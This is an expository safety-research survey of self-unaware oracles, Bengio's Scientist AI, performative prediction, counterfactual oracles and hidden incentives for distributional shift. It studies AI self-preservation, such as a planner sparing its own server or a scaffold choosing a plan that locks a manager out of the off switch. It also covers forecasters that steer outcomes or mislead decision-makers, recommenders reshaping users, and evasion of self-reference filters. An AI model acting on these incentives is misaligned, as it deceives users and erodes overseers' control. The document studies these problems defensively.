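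A smaller version showed a clearer advantage after trial-and-error training, scoring 56.2%, compared with 47.6% for the same base model trained without the planning structure. It also used about a third less reasoning text. Part of this gain may come from the examples SR²AM was trained on first. When Deng and colleagues compared training examples from the same teacher model, those with the planning structure gave an advantage of 1.2 to 3.5 points.

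Trial and error mainly made the larger system's plans longer. The average number of steps in a plan rose by 22.8%, while the share of turns with a plan rose by only 2 percentage points, to about 86%. The researchers did not check whether the system was right to skip planning on the remaining turns.

The configurator can learn from rewards which situations call for a plan, without explicitly estimating what another round of planning would achieve. The plan, however, does forecast the system's own choices, because it lists actions that the system expects to take on later turns.

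### Predicting choices and predicting survival

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) argues that a capable agent's world model has to represent the agent itself. An agent with a body is part of its environment, so a model that leaves it out is incomplete. It will also break down unless it acts to prevent this, so it needs to predict what will keep it working. This argument is convincing for a robot whose battery can run out during a task, but less so for a navigation program, which can compare most routes without any facts about the phone it runs on.

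The work on self-prediction supports the narrower claim that a planner with limited computing power can plan better if it predicts its later choices. None of these systems needed to predict whether it would still be running. Like AIXI, Self-AIXI could not easily learn this from its own experience.

The two kinds of prediction interact when a model contains both. In the navigation example, suppose the program predicts that it will shut down before the junction unless the driver charges the phone. Without the program, the best plan is to go south, which takes 15 minutes. Whether the program is worth keeping on depends on how good a choice it predicts it will make at the junction.

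| Predicted chance of picking the fast turn | Northern road with the program running | Best plan with the program running | Minutes saved by keeping it running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 minutes | North | 5 |
| 90% | 13 minutes | North | 2 |
| 70% | 19 minutes | South | 0 |

The standard search always uses the first row, because it assumes the program will make the best choice. If the program picks the fast turn only 70% of the time, the search overestimates its continuation value by 5 minutes. The search would then recommend a three-minute stop to charge the phone, although a van that went straight south would arrive sooner. With a more accurate model of its own choices, the program would have no reason to keep itself running.

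## Designs that keep the system out of its own model

The navigation program gained from predicting its own choices. Some AI safety researchers think the risks of self-knowledge outweigh such gains, and would deliberately leave the system out of its own model. Two detailed proposals are Steven Byrnes's self-unaware oracle and Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI. An oracle here is a system that answers questions, not the mathematical device behind reflective AIXI. AIXI lacks a self-model because of how its hypotheses work, whereas Byrnes and Bengio proposed the omission as a safety measure for systems that people could build.

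### An oracle with no concept of itself

Byrnes described his idea in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), which he labelled preliminary brainstorming. The system takes in a large body of data, such as the whole internet, and builds a model that predicts missing parts of the data from the rest. It is self-unaware if the model does not represent the system, its parts or its effects as "specially-flagged entities". An oracle running on a supercomputer in Mexico might learn from the news that an AI project uses that supercomputer, but it would not conclude that it is that project, because nothing in its model corresponds to the word "me".

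Byrnes gave three examples. One was an unlimited computer running Solomonoff induction, the method of weighting programs by length that AIXI uses. Another was a future descendant of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time. The last was an algorithm loosely based on the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain. It would learn to predict small pieces of data, then learn the order in which those pieces tend to occur. It would have to omit the real neocortex's way of learning about itself by moving muscles and observing the results.

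An oracle like this cannot represent being asked a question, so Byrnes proposed using ordinary interface code to search its model. To find a cure for cancer, the code would look for the least improbable scenario in which someone discovers one in the next ten years. The scenario might describe university researchers combining an immune therapy with a blood therapy. People would then try that combination.

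Byrnes expected such a system to show no self-preservation, manipulation or deception, because it would not know that it was a calculation in the physical world. He argued that no amount of third-person information produces a first-person perspective, as Lewis's two gods also illustrate. But the bridge planner spared its own server using only third-person facts. The oracle's safety depends more on the query, because the search returns a likely scenario rather than the plan with the highest outcome score. Keeping the oracle running therefore gives a scenario no advantage unless it makes that scenario more likely.

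The description of a likely scenario can still leave out something important. Byrnes imagined an answer that describes cancer disappearing but omits the cause, a plague that has killed everyone. He suggested checking that the scenario's probability is not extremely small and asking follow-up questions, such as how the therapy would affect lifespan. He expected some of the answers to be wrong, but not manipulative.

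### A second query, after the oracle has read the news

Suppose the cure works and the oracle keeps reading the internet, where newspapers report that an AI in Mexico has cured cancer. The oracle will add this AI to its model and try to predict what it does, as it would for anything else in the news. It may even read its own source code. It cannot simulate itself exactly, so its predictions about itself will be approximate.

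Someone now asks for the most probable scenario in which researchers cure Alzheimer's disease. If the model gives a 3% probability to a scenario in which the team in Mexico gets the treatment from its oracle, and 1% to the most likely scenario without an oracle, the search returns the first scenario. The treatment it describes is then the oracle's prediction of its own answer.

Byrnes warned that if the model wrongly predicted that the oracle in Mexico manipulates people, the answer would contain manipulative advice. He thought such a specific mistake extremely unlikely, but as a precaution he would add to the query that the cure must come from a group with no access to any AI oracle. The search would then return the 1% scenario.

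This condition does little harm when the question is about a drug, since a drug works equally well whoever discovers it, but it does more harm when the question is about a plan that relies on consulting the oracle again.

### Whether good prediction requires a self-model

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that anyone knew how to build such a system. He pointed out that predictors are often more accurate when they model their own effects on the world. If medical journals fill with papers about a therapy a few weeks after the oracle names it, a model that connects the two events will predict the papers better. Training for accuracy therefore favours the connection if the data contain any trace of it. Shah thought that the descendant of GPT-2 and the neocortex-like algorithm could both become self-aware, and noted that the description of the second sounded like a human. He agreed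 that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe if someone could build one.

The discussion led Byrnes to withdraw two claims. The first was that any system that computes an output deterministically from its inputs is self-unaware. Shah replied that an agent trained on rewards can be a deterministic program too. The second was that Solomonoff induction is a clear example of a self-unaware system. Byrnes conceded that the predictive program it selects might represent itself. Shah had noted that Solomonoff induction cannot contain an exact copy of itself, but Byrnes answered that self-awareness does not require one. A system could hold the vague but true belief that it is a predictive model on some computer, then search the news to find out which computer.

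One possible remedy is to remove every trace of the system from its data. A commenter who suggested this thought it was unlikely to work, based on his experience at a company that sold advertising insights. The company had removed personal details from its customer data to meet the European legal standard, but later found that it could still narrow any record down to about three people on average.

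Byrnes preferred to block self-knowledge inside the program. To learn that its outputs affect the world, a system needs a record of its own operations, such as writing a 0 to a certain register, and a record of what happened afterwards. Cleaning the data removes the second record, whereas Byrnes would keep the first out of the world model. The program would label each variable as information about the world or about its own workings, and a formal check would verify that the two never mix. He acknowledged that leaks were possible, for example if a timing fault in the code carried information about the hardware into the model.

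Even a perfect block would not stop the oracle from reading about itself in the newspapers. The block would prevent the oracle from identifying the AI in the news as itself, but its world model would still contain a third-person entry for that AI, which is all the bridge planner needed.

Another commenter thought that self-awareness was the wrong thing to worry about. On this view, an agent's model leaves its own action blank, and the agent fills in the action with the best predicted consequences. Whether a system is an agent therefore depends on whether it chooses its words by their predicted effects, not on whether it stores the sentence "I am running on this computer". The commenter also expected people to turn any powerful world model into an agent soon after building it, because agents are useful. Byrnes granted that the temptation to try less safe designs would never go away, but he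 hoped that an oracle able to answer almost any question would help people decide what to do next.

### Self-preservation without foresight

Byrnes claimed that self-unaware systems are safe. A commenter objected that evolution has no self-model, yet it produces organisms that are very good at staying alive. Byrnes replied that there are three levels of self-preservation. At the lowest, a system is no more likely than chance to do things that help it survive. At the next, as with bacteria, it repeats such actions after they have succeeded. At the highest, it takes them from the start because it foresees the benefit. He placed his oracle at the lowest level.

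Another objection was that selection could move oracles up a level even if none of them predicted anything about itself. Suppose there are 100 forecasting projects, and half of them happen to flatter their funders. Each year the funders close 10% of the flattering projects and 40% of the others. After five years, about 30 of the flattering projects and 4 of the others remain. If new projects copy the survivors, most of them will flatter their funders too.

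Byrnes compared this to camera makers copying the features they like into later models, which nobody considers a special danger. The commenter answered that cameras do not learn. That is a good objection, but selection works slowly and can only favour behaviour that has already occurred, so it cannot produce a carefully planned escape on the first attempt.

One participant imagined a program that only tries to fill memory with zeros. It stumbles on a security flaw that lets it overwrite other programs' memory, then on a way to flood the internet with traffic that returns zeros, and eventually on something that kills all life on Earth. The participant admitted the story needed a lot of luck. Byrnes thought that serious danger requires a search through causes and effects in the physical world, which a program without a world model cannot do.

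### Filtering self-reference and dividing up the work

Byrnes proposed his design for oracles. He warned that a self-unaware agent would immediately start to model itself and adjust its behaviour to that model, with hard-to-predict results. A December 2023 proposal still outlined a way to build "selfless" agents, by checking the text that a language model produces as it plans.

The agent may act only after it has written down its reasoning. A separate call to the language model then checks the reasoning for references to the agent itself. If it finds any, the agent discards the reasoning and tries again. The checker does not see the whole context, which makes it harder for the two calls to collude. The agent can add to its long-term memory but never delete from it, and another check inspects this memory after every action.

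The check adds a short call to the language model for every step. A system that already generates 100 solutions and votes on them could take the most popular one that contains no self-reference, with little extra computation. A reviewer pointed out that agents benefit from thinking about their own reasoning, which the check would forbid. The proposal's author agreed that an agent that doesn't reason about itself would be of little use in a robot or among other agents, but thought it could be one part of a larger system, such as a program that only writes code.

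The filter would catch a sentence such as "I must stay online" but might miss "the server in the site office must keep its power", which has the same effect on the bridge. *No-self as an alignment target* proposes training language models not to have a self and testing this partly by how readily they accept shutdown.

A design can also keep self-knowledge in a separate system from the planner. The planner could take in a description of the situation and a goal and return an action, much as a coach advises a client who has explained their situation and goal. The planner's situational awareness (its knowledge that it is an AI, which one it is and what circumstances it is running in) would then be limited to what the description supplied or allowed it to infer.

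In this arrangement, whoever writes the description also decides what the planner's self-model contains. If the site manager leaves the server out, the planner treats the two trenches alike. Separating the parts also limits how the planner can gather information. Capable agents often plan how to find out more, as when a driver pulls over to read a sign, but a planner that depends on someone else's description has to request each new fact and wait for it.

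### Scientist AI

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues published a research plan for a system called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that an agent needs intelligence, goals, and affordances (the actions open to it) to be dangerous. Scientist AI would have as much intelligence as possible, no goals, and only one kind of action, reporting a probability.

Its world model generates theories of cause and effect that could explain the data. Each extra bit of length halves a theory's weight, as in AIXI, and the weight is also proportional to how well the theory predicts the data. The inference machine, a neural network, estimates the probability of a possible answer Y given a question X, averaged over the theories.

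Suppose theory A is two bits shorter than theory B, but B fits the data twice as well. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 2, so A gets 2/3 and B gets 1/3. If A gives a new drug a 3% chance of causing serious harm and B gives it 30%, the combined estimate is 2/3 × 3% + 1/3 × 30% = 12%. A system that relied only on the leading theory would answer 3%.

The design aims to keep the system from choosing answers for their effects. Training compares its predictions with a fixed set of data, never with what happens after people read them. Each question should have exactly one correct probability, so a hidden goal can't influence the choice between equally good answers. The system also keeps no memory between questions, and identical queries get the same result.

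Bengio and colleagues say this system has no built-in situational awareness. They say such awareness comes from observing one's place in the world, keeping a lasting record of it and having enough short-term memory to reason about it. They acknowledge that a hidden agent might still work out its situation from clues in a question, so they suggest not mentioning the AI in questions. If a question has to mention the AI, the user can specify an imaginary world in which it has no effect, for instance because someone deletes its answer immediately.

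Questions about imaginary worlds can lack a defined answer when the data rule those worlds out. The probability of Y given X is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of X. If X has a probability of zero, this is zero divided by zero, and training cannot favour any one answer. Byrnes's condition that no AI oracles exist could cause the same problem in a system whose data make it certain that they do. Under the 2025 plan, such questions would be rejected, and a second copy of the system would check whether releasing an answer could cause harm.

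A planner without memory can still have continuation value. The planner in the site office could help after a flood without remembering its first schedule, as long as someone gave it the new survey data. According to the Scientist AI plan, a user could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do, carrying out the answers and feeding back the results. Asking for plans could bring back the risk of instrumental goals even without a reward.

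### From ignorance to disinterest

Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea. In February 2026, LawZero's *The Scientist AI* gave a non-technical account in which one component generates ideas and a neutral estimator judges them. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) followed with a formal safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The central component, now called the Predictor, may forecast the effects of its own published answers, and the system's safety now depends on the Predictor having no stake in those effects.

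The argument requires "consequence-invariant" training, meaning that the results of releasing an answer never influence how the Predictor learns or which Predictor the developers build next. This rule addresses the worry about selection. In the example of the 100 forecasting projects, the funders broke it every time they kept a project because they liked the effects of its forecasts. A company that replaced its Predictor after customers complained about the answers might break it too.

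A second requirement, described in LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, is that the training data present measurements and proven results as facts, but most other text as claims made by particular people. The system would then treat the sentence "I don't want to be switched off" as evidence about its writer rather than a pattern to imitate. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitating human drives may explain why some current AI systems break safety rules to protect other AIs. Bengio and colleagues specify what sorting the text this way must achieve, but have not yet produced an algorithm that does it.

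Before the system releases an answer, ordinary code called the Scaffold uses the Predictor as a guardrail. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 55% chance. The Scaffold then asks how likely harm would be if it released that figure, and how likely if it released nothing. LawZero supposes that the risk with release is 30%. If the risk without release were 5%, the difference in log-odds would be

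ln(0.30/0.70) − ln(0.05/0.95) ≈ 2.1,

and with a threshold of 1, the Scaffold would withhold the answer.

A planner normally has to recognise its own output in its model before it can predict that output's effects. Here the Scaffold waits for the Predictor to produce the 55% figure, then states it as a fact in the next question. The Predictor can then estimate what will follow without representing itself as the source of the figure, and it does not have to predict its own answer while producing that answer.

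### What the safety argument depends on

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To get a serious harm past the guardrail, a Predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Such coordinated errors should be rare among possible Predictors, and training never rewards them. Bengio similarly claims in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that predictors with goals of their own are an exponentially small share of all predictors.

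The strength of this argument depends on how errors are related. Suppose a disaster requires 30 underestimates, each with a 10% chance of occurring by accident. The chance of all 30 is 1 in 10³⁰ if they are independent, but 1 in 10 if they would all result from a single mistaken assumption. Neural networks use many of the same internal features for different answers, so independence would be a strong assumption. The theorem does not simply assume it, but it requires that dangerous patterns be rare and that training not make them much more common by accident. Neither condition has yet been demonstrated in a working Scientist AI.

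LawZero describes the result as a formal argument that depends on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The result covers only the risk that the Predictor develops hidden goals. It does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated unintentional errors or larger agents that contain the Predictor. It also measures safety by what a perfect reasoner would conclude from the training data, so both that reasoner and the guardrail could miss a danger that is absent from the data.

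In *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, one critic calls the 2025 plan "not doable" and thinks that enough intelligence can easily lead to goals and affordances. The critic would still welcome the short-term plan to train existing language models as guardrails. The 2025 plan's example of repeated queries supports part of the objection, since it shows how a user could add goals and affordances to a predictor, but it does not show that a predictor would acquire them unaided.

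A more practical objection was that customers want agents. Rob Wiblin, introducing a 2026 interview with Bengio, reported that Bengio had extended the design and now believed the Predictor could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubted that the approach would be as sound in practice and feared it would arrive too late to matter. *AI Safety* treats the Predictor as one safeguard among several, alongside independent verification and controls on how the whole system operates.

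### The bridge, with a planner that will be needed again

The bridge example shows what these designs would get wrong when a plan depends on consulting the planner later. In the earlier case with no replacement planner, sparing the server requires a longer trench, which lowers the chance of finishing on time by 0.05, with or without a disruption. The real chance of success is 0.66 with the short trench and 0.81 with the long one.

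Byrnes's original query asks for the least improbable scenario in which the firm finishes the bridge. Suppose the model considers the two trenches equally likely. The most probable successful scenarios are

short trench, no disruption: 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27

long trench, no disruption: 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.255

long trench, disruption, new schedule: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.15

so the oracle describes the short trench. The self-model has nothing to do with this mistake. The likeliest success is one in which nothing goes wrong, and the planner is useful only when something does. A query for a single scenario cannot count that benefit, even if the oracle has read all about the server.

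The firm could instead ask how likely success is with each trench, which is the kind of question Scientist AI answers. The answer depends on what information about the planner the question includes.

| What the question includes | Short trench | Long trench | Plan chosen | Real chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The server and its use after a disruption | 0.66 | 0.81 | Long | 0.81 |
| No mention of the planner | 0.74 | 0.69 | Short | 0.66 |
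| A condition that no AI will help | 0.66 | 0.61 | Short | 0.66 |

The second row again uses a 0.5 chance of success for the short trench after a disruption. Following the 2025 plan's advice to leave the AI out of the question leads to this row, and following Byrnes's condition leads to the third. Both leave the firm 0.15 worse off. In the third row, the system correctly answers a question about a world without AI, and the mistake is using that answer in a world where the firm has an AI planner.

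The Predictor described in 2026 can use the first row, since it may forecast the effects of later answers. It still has no preference between the trenches. But if the Scaffold picks the plan with the highest probability, the whole system searches over plans and will favour those that keep the server on.

Suppose the manager has a 0.2 chance of permanently switching off the server to save electricity before any disruption. The long trench then scores 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.61 = 0.77. A plan that also locks the manager out of the switch scores 0.81, so the Scaffold would choose the lock. If the designers' list of harms covers only injuries and damage, the guardrail may let this plan through. If the list includes people losing control of the server, the Predictor can recognise the harm, but only because its model includes the server and the switch. Leaving the planner out of the model would also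 stop the guardrail from giving this warning.

If a spare copy of the Predictor ran in a distant data centre, the omission would be harmless in this case. The Predictor keeps no memory, so the copy would answer the manager's questions just as well. The real chance would then be 0.86 with the short trench and 0.81 with the long one. A system that left the planner out of its question would still choose the short trench, which would now be the right choice.

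## Forecasters whose outputs change what they forecast

LawZero's plan lets the Predictor forecast the effects of its own answers, as long as those effects never influence its training. Without that condition, even a forecaster that outputs only a single probability may be able to improve its score by changing the event it forecasts.

Forecasts often change what they describe. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues explain that a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. They call such predictions performative. The term comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance changes the world instead of describing it, according to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026). *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) cites Oskar Morgenstern,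 who argued as early as 1928, in his thesis, that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it wrong.

A published plan can also succeed or fail because people read it. If a navigation service sends every driver down the same quiet street, the street jams. If the bridge firm's suppliers believe a schedule that requires steel on day 60, they book the lorries that deliver it on time. A planner has good reason to account for such effects, since people want a plan that works. A forecaster, however, is supposed to tell people what will happen. If its score measures only accuracy, it can do well either by describing the world correctly or by making the world easier to predict.

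### A forecast of a bank run

Suppose a newspaper publishes forecasts of whether depositors will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Some depositors read the forecast and act on it, so a forecast of p makes the real probability of a run

q = 0.1 + 0.8p.

A forecast of 0 leaves a 10% chance of a run, and a forecast of 1 raises it to 90%. The chance rises linearly in between, so the only accurate forecast is 0.5, because 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. This value is called a fixed point.

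A forecaster that ignores its own influence might start by publishing a run probability of 0.9 for many similar banks, and runs then occur at 82% of them. After its engineers retrain it on these results, it publishes 0.82, and runs occur at about 76% of banks. Each round removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 0.5, so after ten rounds the forecast is about 0.54. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if the loss function is well behaved and outcomes are not too sensitive to the forecast. For squared error in this example, it is enough that the slope of the run rate against the forecast, here 0.8, is below 1.

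Retraining can also fail to converge. In one of their examples, an event happens exactly when the forecast is below one half. A forecast of 0 causes the event, so retraining changes the forecast to 1. That prevents the event, so retraining changes the forecast back to 0, and the cycle repeats forever.

Now suppose the forecaster models its influence and picks the forecast with the lowest expected squared error. Its expected loss is

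q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = 0.1 + 0.6p − 0.6p².

This loss is the sum of the squared gap between the forecast and the real probability, (p − q)², and q(1 − q), which measures how unpredictable the outcome is.

| Forecast | Real chance of a run | Squared gap | Unpredictability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
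| 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The accurate forecast has the highest loss, so the forecaster reports 0 or 1. Because these two forecasts have the same loss, the forecaster's score does not favor preventing most bank runs over causing them.

Even the accurate forecast, 0.5, gives depositors very little information. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* shows that forecasts can exactly match the probabilities of outcomes and still explain none of the variation in those outcomes.

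### How far the best-scoring forecast is from the truth

The distortion depends on how much influence the forecaster has. If the real probability were 0.2 + 0.2p, where p is the forecast, the accurate, or stable, forecast would be 0.25. The best-scoring forecast, meaning the one with the lowest expected loss, would be about 0.17, which makes the real probability about 0.23. When the slope (the coefficient of p) is above 0.5, the best-scoring forecast is 0 or 1. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable forecast and the best-scoring one must be close together when influence is weak, but with a slope of 0.8 their bound allows any distance between them.

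Changing the scoring rule doesn't help much. Squared error is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster that cannot affect the outcome gets its best expected score only by reporting what it believes. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) that for every such rule, there are cases where forecasts influence the outcome and an inaccurate forecast scores better than the only accurate one.

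For events with two possible outcomes, they found scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to accuracy as desired. These rules must penalize an error of a given size exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. For three or more outcomes, no rule achieves this. They also simulated 948 random cases with five outcomes, scored with a version of squared error. The distance between the best-scoring forecast and the real probabilities averaged 0.10.

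In their own bank-run example, the response to the forecast is curved, and forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all accurate. Retraining moves forecasts that start below 0.6 to 0.1 and those that start above 0.6 to 0.9. A forecaster that ignores its influence can therefore still leave a bank in serious trouble, although this result depends on where the forecasts started and the forecaster does not search for it.

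### Forecasts for each possible response

A forecaster can avoid some of these problems by giving a separate forecast for each way people might respond. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) use the example of Covid-19 in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. A forecast of many cases may lead officials to impose social distancing, which keeps cases low, while a forecast of few cases may lead them to do nothing, which lets cases rise. Either forecast would then be wrong, but a forecast of "many cases without distancing, few with it" would be right whatever the officials did.

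A plan search needs the same kind of list from its world model, with one forecast for each candidate plan. The list creates a new difficulty, because the forecasts now influence which plan people choose. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, repeats an example from earlier work on decision-making. Suppose plan A would succeed with probability 0.5 and plan B with probability 0.25, and a manager picks whichever plan has the better forecast. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If it reports honestly, the manager picks A and the expected score is

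ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69.

If it reports 0.2 for plan A, the manager picks B and the expected score is

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 ≈ −0.56.

The false forecast steers the manager to the worse plan because that plan's result is easier to predict. Nobody carries out plan A, so nobody finds out that its forecast was wrong. The same distortion could arise inside a planner if its world model were trained for accuracy only on the chosen plan and the training took account of how forecasts affect the choice.

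Hudson's remedy is to use two forecasters and score each by how much better it does than the other. Neither then gains by steering the manager to a predictable plan, because doing so helps both equally. Hudson tested this on small neural networks that advised a simulated decision-maker with eight possible actions. Networks trained on accuracy alone became better at predicting the results of the actions chosen, but their forecasts across all the actions improved at first and then became much worse, and the decision-maker's benefit stopped rising. With the competitive score, both accuracy and benefit kept improving. Training with that score also reduced steering in networks that had already learned to steer. Hudson built the effect of the forecasts on the decision into the training, so the experiment does not test whether ordinary training would produce steering.

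Boeken and colleagues propose scoring a forecaster on an estimate of the gap between its forecast and the probabilities that result from it. In the bank-run table, the score would include only the squared gap, so the accurate forecast of 0.5 would have the lowest loss. But estimating the gap requires more than one outcome per forecast, and these are hard to get for a particular bank.

### Scoring an answer only when nobody reads it

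An oracle can also have no incentive to steer events if it is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke describe such a system, called a counterfactual oracle, in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). After the oracle answers a question, a random process usually shuts it down with a reward of 0, and people then read the answer. Occasionally the process triggers an "erasure" instead. Nobody sees the answer in that case, and an automated system waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for its accuracy.

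The reward is I·S, where S is a proper score for the answer and I is 1 if the answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise. Because the reward can be nonzero only when nobody reads the answer, the oracle's best answer is an accurate forecast of what would happen if nobody read it.

Suppose the chance of a bank run is 0.2 when the newspaper publishes no forecast. The counterfactual oracle answers 0.2. Once depositors read this, the chance rises to 0.26. The answer is then slightly too low, but the oracle has no incentive to change it to 0 or 1.

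Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If the network forecast 6 for a company that would have earned 6, the company earned 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. An accurate published forecast for that company would have been 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for erased forecasts but not for published ones.

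People who ask about dangers may not mind this kind of error. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a prediction of a future risk ideally proves false because people act on it. The paper proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model the oracle uses for planning, not in reality.

Unlike Byrnes's self-unaware oracle, a counterfactual oracle may know exactly what it is, because its protection comes from how it is scored. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses a diagram of causes and effects to show that the actual state of the world has no influence on the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to change that state. The oracle also has no incentive to trick people into releasing it. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that some possible answer would do this, but the oracle would get no reward for giving it,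 because it has already shut down with a reward of 0 before anyone can read the answer.

The protection can fail if there is a second oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn users whose answer is erased not to ask another oracle the same question, since the score would then depend on a world in which people had read the other oracle's answer. Suppose two newspapers have counterfactual oracles that forecast the same bank run, and each forecasts the run as if depositors will read only the other's forecast. Then p₁ = 0.1 + 0.8p₂ and p₂ = 0.1 + 0.8p₁, so both forecasts are 0.5, the fixed point that forecasting an unread world was supposed to avoid.

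### What past data cannot settle

In *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023), Rubi and Johannes call an oracle "consequence-blind" if it ignores the effect of its own output on what it predicts, and "consequence-aware" if it takes that effect into account. In the bank-run example, the retrained forecaster was consequence-blind and the one that reported 0 or 1 was consequence-aware.

Their main argument is that training an oracle on historical data does not determine whether it will report its honest estimate or look for the answer that scores best after allowing for its own influence. The events in the records happened before the oracle made any forecasts, so its forecasts could not have affected them. Both kinds of oracle therefore give the same answer on every training example, and they differ only once people begin to read the forecasts.

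They see some reason to expect honesty. Both oracles have to estimate the probabilities, but the second must also calculate which report would score best, and this extra step brings no benefit in training. Training may therefore favour the simpler behaviour. Even so, they think complete consequence-blindness is unlikely to arise by default and know of no training method that would make it more likely.

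*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests a test in which researchers tell a model that they will do whatever it says, then ask which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. They repeat the question after telling the model that they will ignore its answer. If the model favours simple experiments only in the first case, that would suggest it is choosing answers that are easy to make true.

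The same gap in the data affects whether an oracle has a reason to keep running. An oracle might maximise its total accuracy over all the questions it will ever answer, or minimise its total error. Suppose its expected squared error on each future question is 0.1. If it scores each answer as 1 minus the error, another question adds 0.9 to its total, and it does better when people keep asking. If it scores each answer as minus the error, another question subtracts 0.1, and it does better when they stop. Lowering every reward had the same effect on AIXI. The training data cannot show which total the oracle has learned to use if its answers in training never affected how many questions followed.

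Researchers call an oracle myopic if it considers only the current question. Such an oracle has no reason to influence whether people consult it again. Rubi and Johannes think myopia may be the default result of many training methods, but they know of no reliable way to produce it or test for it.

### Steering by selection

A learner can be selected for influencing its later inputs even if it has no world model. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built tests that show this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs that its own behaviour causes. An incentive to cause such a change is "hidden" if the system behaves as though the incentive did not exist.

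In the simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers at each step. Both average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other will be exactly 0 at the next step. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Predicting 0 for both gives an expected squared error of 2 per step. Holding one prediction just above 0.5 raises its expected error from 1 to about 1.25 but cuts the other error to 0 from the next step on, so the total falls to about 1.25.

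Ordinary training reduces the present error, which moves both predictions towards 0. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners at once and compares them at regular intervals. It replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, then randomly alters settings such as how fast each one learns. A learner whose prediction happens to exceed 0.5 has a low error at the next comparison, so the outer loop copies it.

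Without the outer loop, learners almost never exploited the incentive. With it, large populations often did, especially when comparisons were more frequent. The learner has only two adjustable numbers, so it has no self-model that a designer could remove to prevent the steering. Using an outer loop to select learners would also break LawZero's rule for training the Predictor.

Their other test is a game that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates receives 0 per step, and one that always defects receives −0.5. The researchers set the agents to value only the present reward, so the agents should defect. They did under ordinary training, but they often cooperated under population-based training.

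This happened even when the outer loop compared the agents after every step, so the loop could not have been selecting only for rewards over a longer period. Krueger and colleagues suggest that it was also responding to a correlation between cooperation and reward at the same step, since an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated at the previous step and is now receiving the benefit.

A similar correlation misled Q-learning even without an outer loop. If the agent's previous move were random, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −0.5. But when an agent seldom changes its move, a defection usually follows another defection and earns −0.5, while cooperation usually follows cooperation and earns 0, so cooperating looks better. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. It behaved rather like the planners that treated their own choice as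 evidence about a copy's choice, although it had no beliefs about copies or itself.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried context swapping, which moves the learners between separate copies of the environment at every step. A learner that gives up reward now to improve its environment leaves the benefit to the next learner there, so it no longer looks better than the others. Swapping reduced steering to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests. The main exception was in the game, where a population of ten agents compared after every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

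### A recommender that changes its users

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. At each step, the recommender picks an article for a user and tries to predict which one the user will click. Showing an article makes that type of user more interested in its topic. Users who like what they see come back more often, and the others gradually stop coming. The recommender can therefore become more accurate by learning its users' tastes, changing those tastes, or losing the users who are hard to predict.

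The researchers ran the simulation 20 times with population-based training and 20 times without it. In the runs with it, 20 recommenders competed, with comparisons every ten steps. Their accuracy rose faster, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained.

Some change happens in the simulation whatever the recommender does, so the evidence for steering is the difference between the two kinds of training. Below about 60% accuracy, recommenders trained with the outer loop changed their users less than the others did. Above that level, they changed their users more than equally accurate recommenders trained without it, which suggests that only fairly good predictors could exploit the incentive.

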